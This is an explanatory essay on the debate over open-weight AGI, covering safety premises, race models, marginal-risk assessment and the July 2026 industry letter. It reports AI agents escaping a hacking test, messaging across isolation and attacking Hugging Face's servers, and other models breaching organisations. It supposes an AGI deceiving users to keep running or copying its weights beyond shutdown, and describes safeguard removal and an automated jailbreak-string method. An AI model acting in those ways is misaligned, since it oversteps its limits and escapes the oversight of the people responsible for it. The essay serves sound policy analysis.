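Hyperon, which is not primarily a language model, stores knowledge in the Atomspace, a large network of linked items. One link might record that cats are animals, how probable this is, and how much evidence supports it. Several methods work on the same network. A logical reasoner draws conclusions from the links, an evolutionary procedure breeds small programs and keeps the best, and neural networks find patterns. Goertzel expects one method to help when another gets stuck. Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are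 also part of the network, so the system can inspect and rewrite them.

Hyperon's developers write its code in public, so its development is more open than that of gpt-oss. But most of what a running system learned would be in its Atomspace, and someone who had only the code would have to teach a new system from the beginning. For Hyperon to be fully open, its developers would need to publish the Atomspace as well.

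SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017, is a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay in a digital token. It keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Under decentralised control, machines belonging to many owners would run parts of an AGI, published rules would determine who could use it, and token holders would vote on changes to those rules. Holders have already voted on some matters, including the 2024 merger of the token with those of other projects.

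A few people can control an AGI even when many have a vote. If 1,000 people hold tokens that each carry one vote, but ten of them own 60% of the tokens, those ten can outvote the other 990. Hardware could concentrate control further. If the AGI ran well only in a large data centre, the data centre's owner could shut it down or run an altered copy, whatever the token holders decided.

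## The argument that AGI cannot be both open and safe

Goertzel wants to prevent any one person or company from controlling AGI. Many people who work on AI safety worry more about the reverse, an AGI in so many hands that nobody can stop the worst of its users. Their case against releasing the weights has five premises:

1. An AGI could give someone catastrophic help, for example with a biological weapon, or could act catastrophically by itself.
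2. Anyone who holds its weights can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall the weights after their release.
4. Among all the people who could then use the AGI, some would try to cause great harm.
5. Society could not adapt its defences fast enough to stop them.

The conclusion is that releasing the weights of an AGI would be unacceptably dangerous.

### Dangerous help and removable safeguards

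Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of AGI. People have already downloaded models that meet the loosest definitions, and no catastrophe has resulted. A system that met METR's standard could plan and direct an expert project lasting months, including a weapons project, though somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

Dario Amodei fears that the laboratory work may not be much of an obstacle. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, he writes that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He treats this as a concern to be settled by testing. The premise is plausible for an AGI at METR's level, but the argument would be clearer if it were about the specific dangerous ability rather than "AGI".

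The evidence for the second premise is much better. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, but hundreds of versions of it without safeguards appeared after its release.

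Safeguards on closed models fail too. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), dozens of technology companies point out that people can breach or misuse closed models, and that outsiders may not be able to detect a failure. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University whose research depends on open models, accepts that closed safeguards are imperfect. But in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he compares an open model to a pistol left on a table and a closed model to one locked in a cabinet. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights would escape its developer's filters and monitoring, so the premise applies to stolen weights as much as to published ones.

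The premise would become false if developers found safeguards that survived hostile fine-tuning, but critics say the methods tried so far weaken a model's useful abilities or fail against determined attackers.

### A release that nobody can undo

Even the companies defending open weights in the letter accept the third premise. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

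A model soon becomes obsolete as a product, but one that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. The need for hardware is a more serious obstacle to misuse, but it limits the number of users only until someone makes the model smaller or computing gets cheaper.

Irreversibility can make it wise to wait even when a release would probably do good. Suppose a developer sees a 90% chance that releasing its model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and a 10% chance that it would do damage worth 30 a year instead. One year of either public use or private testing would reveal which. If the developer could withdraw the model after a year, immediate release would have an expected value of

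0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87,

while testing first would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. It should release the model at once. If it cannot withdraw the model, immediate release is worth only

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60,

and it should test first. This is a case for delay, not for permanent secrecy, and it works only if testing would reveal the danger.

### How many people would try

The fourth premise is harder to judge. A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …*, criticises well-known scenarios for focusing on a few leading companies and governments. It predicts that open models will reach many more dangerous users, including states such as North Korea that may never be able to train a frontier model themselves.

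Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied below the post that few groups want to build such viruses. He would be much more concerned if someone could show him, say, ten groups that wanted to and lacked only the expertise a language model could provide. He would also want evidence that a lack of expertise had held such groups back.

Ten would be enough to matter. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding with an AGI's help, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But nobody has established that there are ten. The premise is much better supported for computer crime, since many people already break into computers for money.

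### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use a released model too. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's most advanced models, which were closed, escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards hindered the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

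*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general way to weigh such cases. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders only if they meet the same conditions, have a workable defence, and can get it to everyone at risk.

The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those in the middle, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who could almost have found it themselves, while code helps less skilled people who could not have written it. Weights particularly help people who cannot afford to train the model. An AGI's weights could extend the zone to people with much less skill, because the system itself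 would supply much of the skill needed to use it.

Many AI researchers have borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. This tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Critics reasoned the same way when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

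Shevlane and Dafoe object that attackers who use AI often exploit people's habits instead of faulty code. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection may not help much either, because attackers can run their fakes through a published detector and use only the ones it misses.

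Other fields show how badly the software analogy can mislead. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. The analogy fits nuclear engineering even less well, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out benefits outside security, such as economic growth, and they were writing when the main worry was fake text and speech. The analogy with disclosing software flaws works better for AI that hacks computers, because defenders can run the same model on their own software and patch the flaws it finds, though many organisations are slow to install patches.

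Pandemics are much harder to defend against than hacking. Amodei points out that defence against a new virus takes years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The fifth premise is therefore most convincing for biological attacks, but the number of willing attackers is least certain there. Hacking has plenty of willing attackers, but defenders have better tools. The argument needs both premises, the one about attackers and the one about defence, to hold for the same kind of attack. Biology is the likelier candidate because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

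Kokotajlo gave another answer to the fifth premise in the same discussion. He suggested that by the time an open model became that dangerous, the leading developers would have an "army of superintelligences" that could find terrorist groups and stop them. He was not confident of this. His answer assumes that closed models stay far ahead and that their owners can be trusted with unprecedented powers of surveillance.

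### Many copies and no off switch

Loss of control doesn't require the fourth premise, because a careless user is enough. Someone might give an AGI money, internet access and a vague goal, then stop paying attention. Others might deliberately run it without supervision to see what happens.

Suppose 100,000 people run copies of an AGI, and its developer discovers that it sometimes deceives its users to keep itself running. If the model is closed, the developer can stop or correct every copy on its computers the same day. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version, but even if 99% of users install it, 1,000 faulty copies will still be running, possibly without anyone knowing where they all are.

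Closed weights don't guarantee control either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But a developer that keeps the weights can at least shut down the copies it runs. If a model copied its own weights to computers elsewhere, the developer would lose the ability to shut down every copy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), doubts the more hopeful view that many AGIs would hold one another in check and so prevent any single one from doing extreme damage. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same published design might also share the same flaw, and openness makes common designs more likely. But openness also makes it more likely that there will be many developers, so Bostrom considers its overall effect on diversity unclear.

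Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, its developer can delay publication until someone has repaired the defect. If researchers learned to make an AGI reliably safe, and users could not easily undo that work, loss of control would largely cease to be a reason against releasing it openly, but misuse would still be one.

### Bostrom on kinds of openness

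Bostrom was mainly concerned with code and scientific ideas, and did not list model weights among the things to open. He thought nearly any increase in openness would be good in the short term, because code and ideas cost almost nothing to share and more people could benefit from them. He made exceptions for some applications, such as autonomous weapons.

He considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. Different kinds of openness affect these problems differently.

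| What a developer shares | Main long-term benefit | Main long-term danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas, code and data | A small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI | A closer race leaves less time for safety |
| Abilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can contribute, and every developer can use the results | The details may reveal how to build more capable AI |
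| Goals, plans and governance | Competitors have more reason to trust one another | Little, in Bostrom's view |

A major worry about openness is that it makes the race to build AGI closer. Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to make its finished AI safe. With a two-year lead, it can take that time. If its rivals have the same ideas and code and are only a month behind, stopping may hand the lead to someone less careful. The leader faces a similar problem if safety precautions make its AI a hundred times slower. With enough competitors, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

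*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race also leaves less time for safety work at each level of AI ability, and shifts both people and AI systems from that work to making models more capable.

Openness is less certain to help with the political problem than its supporters hope. Suppose AGI requires three new ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within a few years. If everyone works in secret, her chance of finding all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Ten such researchers working together have a 65% chance of finding each idea (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about a 28% chance of finding all three, 276 times hers. If others have already published two of the ideas, the group's advantage shrinks to 6.5 times.

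Publishing ideas helps small groups when ideas are scarce, but when computing power is scarce it helps whoever owns the most hardware, because everyone already has the ideas. Publishing a model's weights is different because it gives a small group the result of a training run it could never have paid for.

Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, to get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers. OpenAI later did much the same. Bostrom saw a difficulty with this plan, because a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share AGI. He also noted that if going from closed to open is easier than going from open to closed, there is a case for starting closed.

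### A model of the race

Bostrom's concern about close races draws on a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

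A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill affects who wins the race more than skimping on safety does.

In a race between two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Starting from full safety, a team that lowers *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams keep full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

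Now suppose both capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.3. If the leader's safety level is above 0.3, its rival can overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of building a safe AI. At this level of enmity, the rival prefers any such chance to losing, so the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and it wins with a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

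The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for three different races:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Releasing weights could make a race more dangerous by giving more teams a strong starting point and letting everyone measure what the developer has achieved. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that even publishing test results could have this effect, because a developer that learns it is behind may sacrifice safety to catch up.

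But the model doesn't show that secrecy is generally safer. Total ignorance always carries the least risk, but companies that constantly test their AI models have a fair idea of their own abilities, so the realistic comparison is between the last two rows. Public knowledge is safer in the final column, where enmity is lower and skimping on safety matters more.

A newer model also counts against secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a careful pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. The case for keeping weights private is therefore stronger than the case for keeping capabilities secret.

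### Why safety research is different

The five premises are about weights, so they alone are not an argument against publishing safety research. Nobody can take back a published paper on detecting deception in AI systems, but the paper doesn't give its readers an AGI. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else.

That condition excludes some papers. A detailed account of how testers drew dangerous abilities out of a model would also help an attacker who had a similar model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends that developers normally give only a general description of how they trained a tested model. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that fixes for faults in models should spread widely, but that a publicly shared technique could compromise the safety of a powerful model. A researcher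 can usually publish the finding and withhold the few details that would help an attacker. Weights are harder to divide this way, because the same numbers produce both the useful and the dangerous abilities.

### How far supporters take the argument

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. Those who accept the argument that AGI cannot be both open and safe mostly apply it to future systems, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that openness and safety are compatible. They want stricter conditions for release as models become more capable, with some weights perhaps going only to verified users.

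Amodei stated his position after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. He refused to sign the industry letter, but wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open models would not address the danger, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything.

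Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban. Such a rule might still keep an AGI's weights private if it barred developers from releasing models that failed. But the decision would depend on evidence about that particular system, so Amodei does not have to claim that open AGI is always unsafe.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics suspect an attempt to shape regulation for commercial advantage, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Artzi finds self-interest among supporters of open models too. Nvidia, for instance, gains when many companies train and run models, because it might then be that none grows strong enough to design its own chips. These motives are a good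 reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't settle whether an AGI's safeguards would survive release.

A more practical objection is that restraint by some developers achieves little if others release their models anyway. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' similar argument that someone else will soon publish the same work. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

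This is a fair answer to a developer who wants to be excused, but it doesn't help a government that has no power over foreign developers. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too.

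## The argument that open development makes AGI safer

People who favour open development of AGI usually give some combination of four reasons. Each depends on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

| Reason for openness | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It stops a few people from controlling AGI | Control of an AGI brings enormous power, nobody outside a closed project can restrain the people in charge, and publication would spread the power |
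| It exposes faults | Developers miss or hide faults, outsiders with more access can find them, and somebody can then repair them |
| It arms defenders | Attackers will have capable AI, defenders need something comparable, and wide access helps them more than it helps attackers |
| Secrecy will fail anyway | Rivals will catch up or thieves will take the weights, and the delay is not worth what secrecy costs |

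Few supporters think these reasons hold for every possible system. Elizabeth Seger, who directs technology policy at the British think tank Demos, says in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that most people accept release could one day become too dangerous. They disagree about when that would happen and at what level of ability.

### Control by a few people

Yann LeCun expects AI systems to supply much of what people read and learn, and he does not want a handful of companies to control them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his view that the benefits of open platforms are "overwhelming" and include cultural diversity. Mark Zuckerberg also argued in his 2024 essay that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) opposes releasing some future models,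 but it takes seriously the concern that restricting access would leave a few laboratories in control of AI's future.

AGI developers' good intentions may not be enough to prevent abuse. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, Bill Hibbard compared AGI developers to elected officials and company directors, who act for others but may be tempted to serve themselves. Society guards against this by making officials and directors act in the open. Hibbard acknowledged that humanity has probably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. But he argued that those who control such weapons have little to gain from using them, because that would destroy wealth and their own legitimacy, whereas an elite could use AI selfishly without destroying anything, and could also use it to stop everyone else from developing AI.

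That is a good answer to the risk of abuse by the people who keep the secret, but it does not address abuse by outsiders, which is the usual reason for keeping weapon designs secret.

Relying on a few suppliers can hurt people even if nobody abuses power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent AI from a few companies. In summer 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A business with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Downloaded models cannot be recalled, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects users if a supplier or government changes its mind.

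The weakest premise is that publication would spread the power. Suppose a company with a million processors and a town council with eight both download an AGI, and each copy needs eight processors. The company can run 125,000 copies and the council can run one. Publication gives the council a way to leave its supplier and to check what the company says about the system, but it does not make the council as powerful as the company. AI Frontiers also concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to build frontier models, and that those willing to share them may later stop.

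Seger and colleagues would prefer democratic oversight of AI development to publishing model weights. Oversight could restrain a company without giving its model to criminals, but it requires a competent and honest government, and some people fear governments more than companies. The best reason to prefer publishing weights as a check on power is that it doesn't depend on a regulator, though dictators can download the weights too.

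### Whether examining weights is like reading code

Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly as it changed. He thought the next best thing was to let as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in its design, an idea programmers express as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Open review works for software because programmers can read the source code. If a program lets anyone log in with an empty password, a programmer can find the line that checks the password and correct it without changing the rest. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and a single weight may contribute a little to many kinds of behaviour, so finding what makes a model deceive its users is more like studying a brain than reading code.

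People with the weights can still do experiments that users of a closed service cannot. They can record the model's internal activity while it answers, alter some of the numbers and see what changes, or fine-tune the model to find out whether a behaviour its developer tried to remove comes back. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. A program used the weights to calculate which changes to a string made a compliant answer more likely, kept the best ones and repeated the process. Seger and colleagues report that the strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. This alerted the closed developers to a shared fault, but also showed attackers how to exploit it.

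Finding a fault improves safety only if somebody can repair it. Seger and colleagues argue that looking for a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and computing, and that the remedies are often complicated and hard to apply. Faults in an open model can also spread to modified versions of it. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. A fault in an original model may remain in thousands of versions whose makers never hear about it.

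Developers can let outsiders examine a model without publishing it. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors deeper access to closed models. Supporters of openness can fairly object that developers would choose their own critics under a voluntary scheme, but a law could give independent auditors a right to examine the weights without making them public. The need for scrutiny is a stronger argument for that kind of access than for publication, although auditing alone would miss the work of people whom nobody thought to approve.

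### Tools for defenders

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, called for "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop protective technologies, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air, faster than those that help attackers. This principle favours releasing a model only if it helps defenders more than attackers. It is hard to apply to an AGI, because the same weights would help both.

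Hibbard was more confident. He expected benign and competent people to build better AIs than malicious ones could, and the good AIs to stop the bad ones. His reasons were that liberal democracies led the world in science and that progress would be gradual enough for them to react.

In computer security, defenders can benefit from having the same model as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an open model can find 95 of them. If the model always misses the same five, an attacker using it can find only flaws that the program's maker could have found first. The outcome then depends on speed. If users have installed patches for only 80 of the flaws when the attack begins, the attacker can still exploit the other 15, and may need only one. An attacker might also fine-tune the model until it finds some of the five it missed. The example supports giving defenders wide access, and early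 access even more. If the maker gets the model three months before everyone else, it can patch the 95 flaws before attackers start looking.

Nobody can patch a human body in that way, so the argument is weaker for pandemics. AI Frontiers replies that model safeguards are not the only barrier. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and banks can block payments. It also judged in August 2025 that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. That judgement predates the 2026 models. Barriers such as screening also have to stop more people as AI supplies more of the expertise that attackers used to lack.

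### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a test of how much control a closed developer has. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

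OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done, even though it had the weights, the computers and the records. Anthropic, another closed developer, also lost track of its models. At the end of July, it disclosed that they had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents show that keeping weights closed does not ensure control. Publishing the weights would not necessarily have been safer, because OpenAI could at least act to contain agents that ran on computers it controlled. There is no way to know whether outside researchers with the weights would have noticed the danger earlier.

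The attack is better evidence for the argument about defence, because Hugging Face had to switch from a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, to the open-weight GLM 5.2. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that Fable 5's guardrails could not detect that the company was defending itself, and that with GLM 5.2 it contained the attack "very quickly".

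An open model helped because Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to use it. The developer of a closed model could remove this advantage by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, if it could verify them during an emergency. GLM 5.2 was also probably less capable than the agents it helped stop. If so, defenders may not always need the weights of the most powerful models.

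### Whether secrecy can last

Closed weights are attractive to thieves and easy to carry. In 2023, Seger and colleagues noted that a model's weights usually took up less than 256 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Zuckerberg made a similar point in his essay to argue that closing American models would not keep them from China. Meta had given the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it approved, but they were publicly available online about a week later.

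Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. If that trend held, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $100 million to match 27 months later. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, shortens the wait. In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei accepts that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that restricting access will keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors.

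A temporary secret can still be worth keeping. Security researchers, for example, keep a software flaw secret while its maker fixes it. Delaying a dangerous model's public release by a year would give hospitals time to secure their computers. The delay achieves little if nobody uses the time to prepare, or if a rival has already published an equally dangerous model.

A spy agency that steals an AGI's weights also has good reason to keep them to itself, so a theft may add one dangerous user where publication would add thousands. The Llama leak shows that the weights could still spread. But if weights are easy to steal, the developer can guard them better instead of publishing them. Amodei would also try to lengthen the delay by keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping industrial-scale distillation.

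### Goertzel and Pitt's open AGI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) combined several of these arguments in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* while working on OpenCog, the forerunner of Goertzel's Hyperon. They hoped to improve the odds of a friendly AGI but thought no method could guarantee one, and they did not claim to have proved that openness was safer. They distrusted self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints", and observed that secrecy gives poor protection against malicious people because somebody can seize a closed project by force or defect from it.

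Many of their nine proposals, such as giving an AGI stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages, would suit a closed project just as well. Their case for openness depends more on who teaches the AGI. They wanted it to learn from a wide variety of people, for instance by controlling characters in online games, and to consult people while it improved itself, so that no small team's values would decide how it turned out. But anyone can take open code and run a copy that doesn't consult people.

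Goertzel and Pitt also proposed a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one began to behave badly, the others could correct it. They conceded that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more capable than the rest. The community would work better if the AGIs could inspect one another's thoughts, which is easier when a system stores knowledge as explicit statements rather than in billions of weights.

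Goertzel and Pitt also proposed developing AGI sooner rather than later. The same ideas produce slower progress on weaker computers, so an early start would give ethical theory time to keep up. The argument was reasonable in 2012, when they saw no danger that AGI research would advance faster than ethical theory. It is much weaker now that companies have the powerful hardware that Goertzel and Pitt wanted to get ahead of.

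They admitted that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of published dangerous knowledge, apparently because few have the skill to turn it into working technology. But an AGI could supply that skill, so terrorists' limited use of such knowledge so far is poor evidence about what they would do with an AGI.

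### The letter of July 2026

The industry letter that Amodei refused to sign, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", appeared on 24 July 2026. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent restrictions while the White House debated how to respond to advanced Chinese models. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also make most of the safety arguments, claiming that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses, that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

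The letter does not mention AGI, and signing it does not commit a company to publishing anything. A company could sign it and still think an AGI's weights should stay private.

Published counts of the signatories differ because organisations kept joining. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from that list. PPC Land reported 77 signatories around 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Axios reported that Anthropic was by then the only frontier laboratory that had declined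 to sign.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. The signatories gave no measurements for either claim, and Amodei's answer was also mostly a prediction, which is why he wanted tests before release.

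### Commercial motives

Each side suspects the other of protecting its income. CSET quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, as saying that lobbyists for some large companies call AI dangerous because those companies would rather not compete with open source. Amodei says that protecting Anthropic from competition has never been his goal.

Companies can also profit from openness. Seger and colleagues point out that a company that publishes a model can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and gain a good reputation. Startups want cheap models to build on. Two days before the letter, more than 200 of them warned the US government that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

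Financial interest does not fully explain who signed the letter. Google and OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not, though all three depend on selling access to closed models. Google and OpenAI may have seen little downside to signing, since the letter allowed them to keep their best models closed.

None of these motives makes an argument false. Nvidia profits from open models and Anthropic may lose customers to them, but researchers can investigate whether outsiders find faults in open models, and whether those models could help someone make a pathogen, without trusting either company. Motives matter more when people have only a company's word. If a developer says that its unreleased model is too dangerous to publish, outsiders cannot test the claim, and the developer has a financial reason to make it. An independent examination of the model would be better evidence than the developer's statement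 or critics' suspicions.

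## How far open models trail closed ones, and what risk they add

An open model adds danger only if attackers can do more with it than they could without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference marginal risk and sets out six steps for assessing it. For example, the steps could be used to assess the worry that criminals will use a new open model to break into hospitals' computers and demand a ransom.

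1. Define the threat. Who would attack whom, and what would they use the model for?
2. Estimate the existing risk. How often do criminals already succeed with other tools, including closed models?
3. Examine the existing defences, such as backups and software updates.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, by comparing what criminals can do with it and without it.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own weak points first.
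6. State the assumptions, for instance that criminals can afford the hardware, and say how uncertain the answer is.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check published studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Most studies had skipped some of the steps, so the research could not establish how much risk open models added. The team also worked through two cases themselves, and judged the added risk low for automated bug-finding and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. The bug-finding judgment dates from 2024 and is worth revisiting in light of the open models of 2026.

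### A worked example

A short calculation covers most of the fourth step:

extra successful attacks = attackers × rise in each one's yearly chance of success × years until an equivalent model is available anyway.

Suppose 200 criminal groups attack hospitals, and the model raises each group's yearly chance of success from 5% to 8%. Someone else will release an equivalent model in six months. The release then causes

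200 × (0.08 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 3

extra successful attacks. Criminals would succeed eight times in those six months, perhaps using the model every time, but five of the attacks would have succeeded without it. If the equivalent model were only one month away, the release would cause half an extra attack on average.

The release may also attract newcomers. If 100 more groups went from no chance of success to an 8% chance, they would add four successful attacks, bringing the total increase to seven. But if hospitals used the model to repair their systems and cut every group's chance to 3%, the 300 groups would succeed 4.5 times, slightly less often than the original 200 would have without the release.

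A closed model that refuses to attack hospitals does not count as equivalent here, however capable it is. The period usually ends when another developer publishes comparable weights, and in 2026 that could happen quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, its competitor Moonshot AI announced the stronger Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Each release could look nearly harmless by this calculation, because a comparable model was only weeks away. Yet attackers had much better tools in September than in May. The staged release of GPT-2 raised the same problem, which a government can avoid by assessing the whole series of releases together.

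### How researchers measure the lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders with access to the best closed models have that long to prepare before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

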